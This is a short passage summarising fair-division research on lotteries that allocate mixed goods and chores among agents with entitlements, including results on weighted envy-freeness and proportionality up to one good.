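*Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) extends the lottery to mixtures of goods and unwelcome tasks. The envious agent may then hand over a task instead of receiving a good. Separate lotteries for the goods and the tasks would still be fair in expectation, but the same agent might be unlucky in both. The paper's method therefore draws the tasks first, and the lottery for the goods depends on the result.

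These guarantees require additive valuations. Hoefer and colleagues show that weighted envy-freeness in expectation can conflict with both WEF1T and weighted proportionality up to one good if one of two agents wants only a single good. They also show that when each agent's value for a bundle is the highest of several additive valuations, a lottery can still guarantee weighted proportionality in expectation and weighted proportionality up to one good in every outcome.
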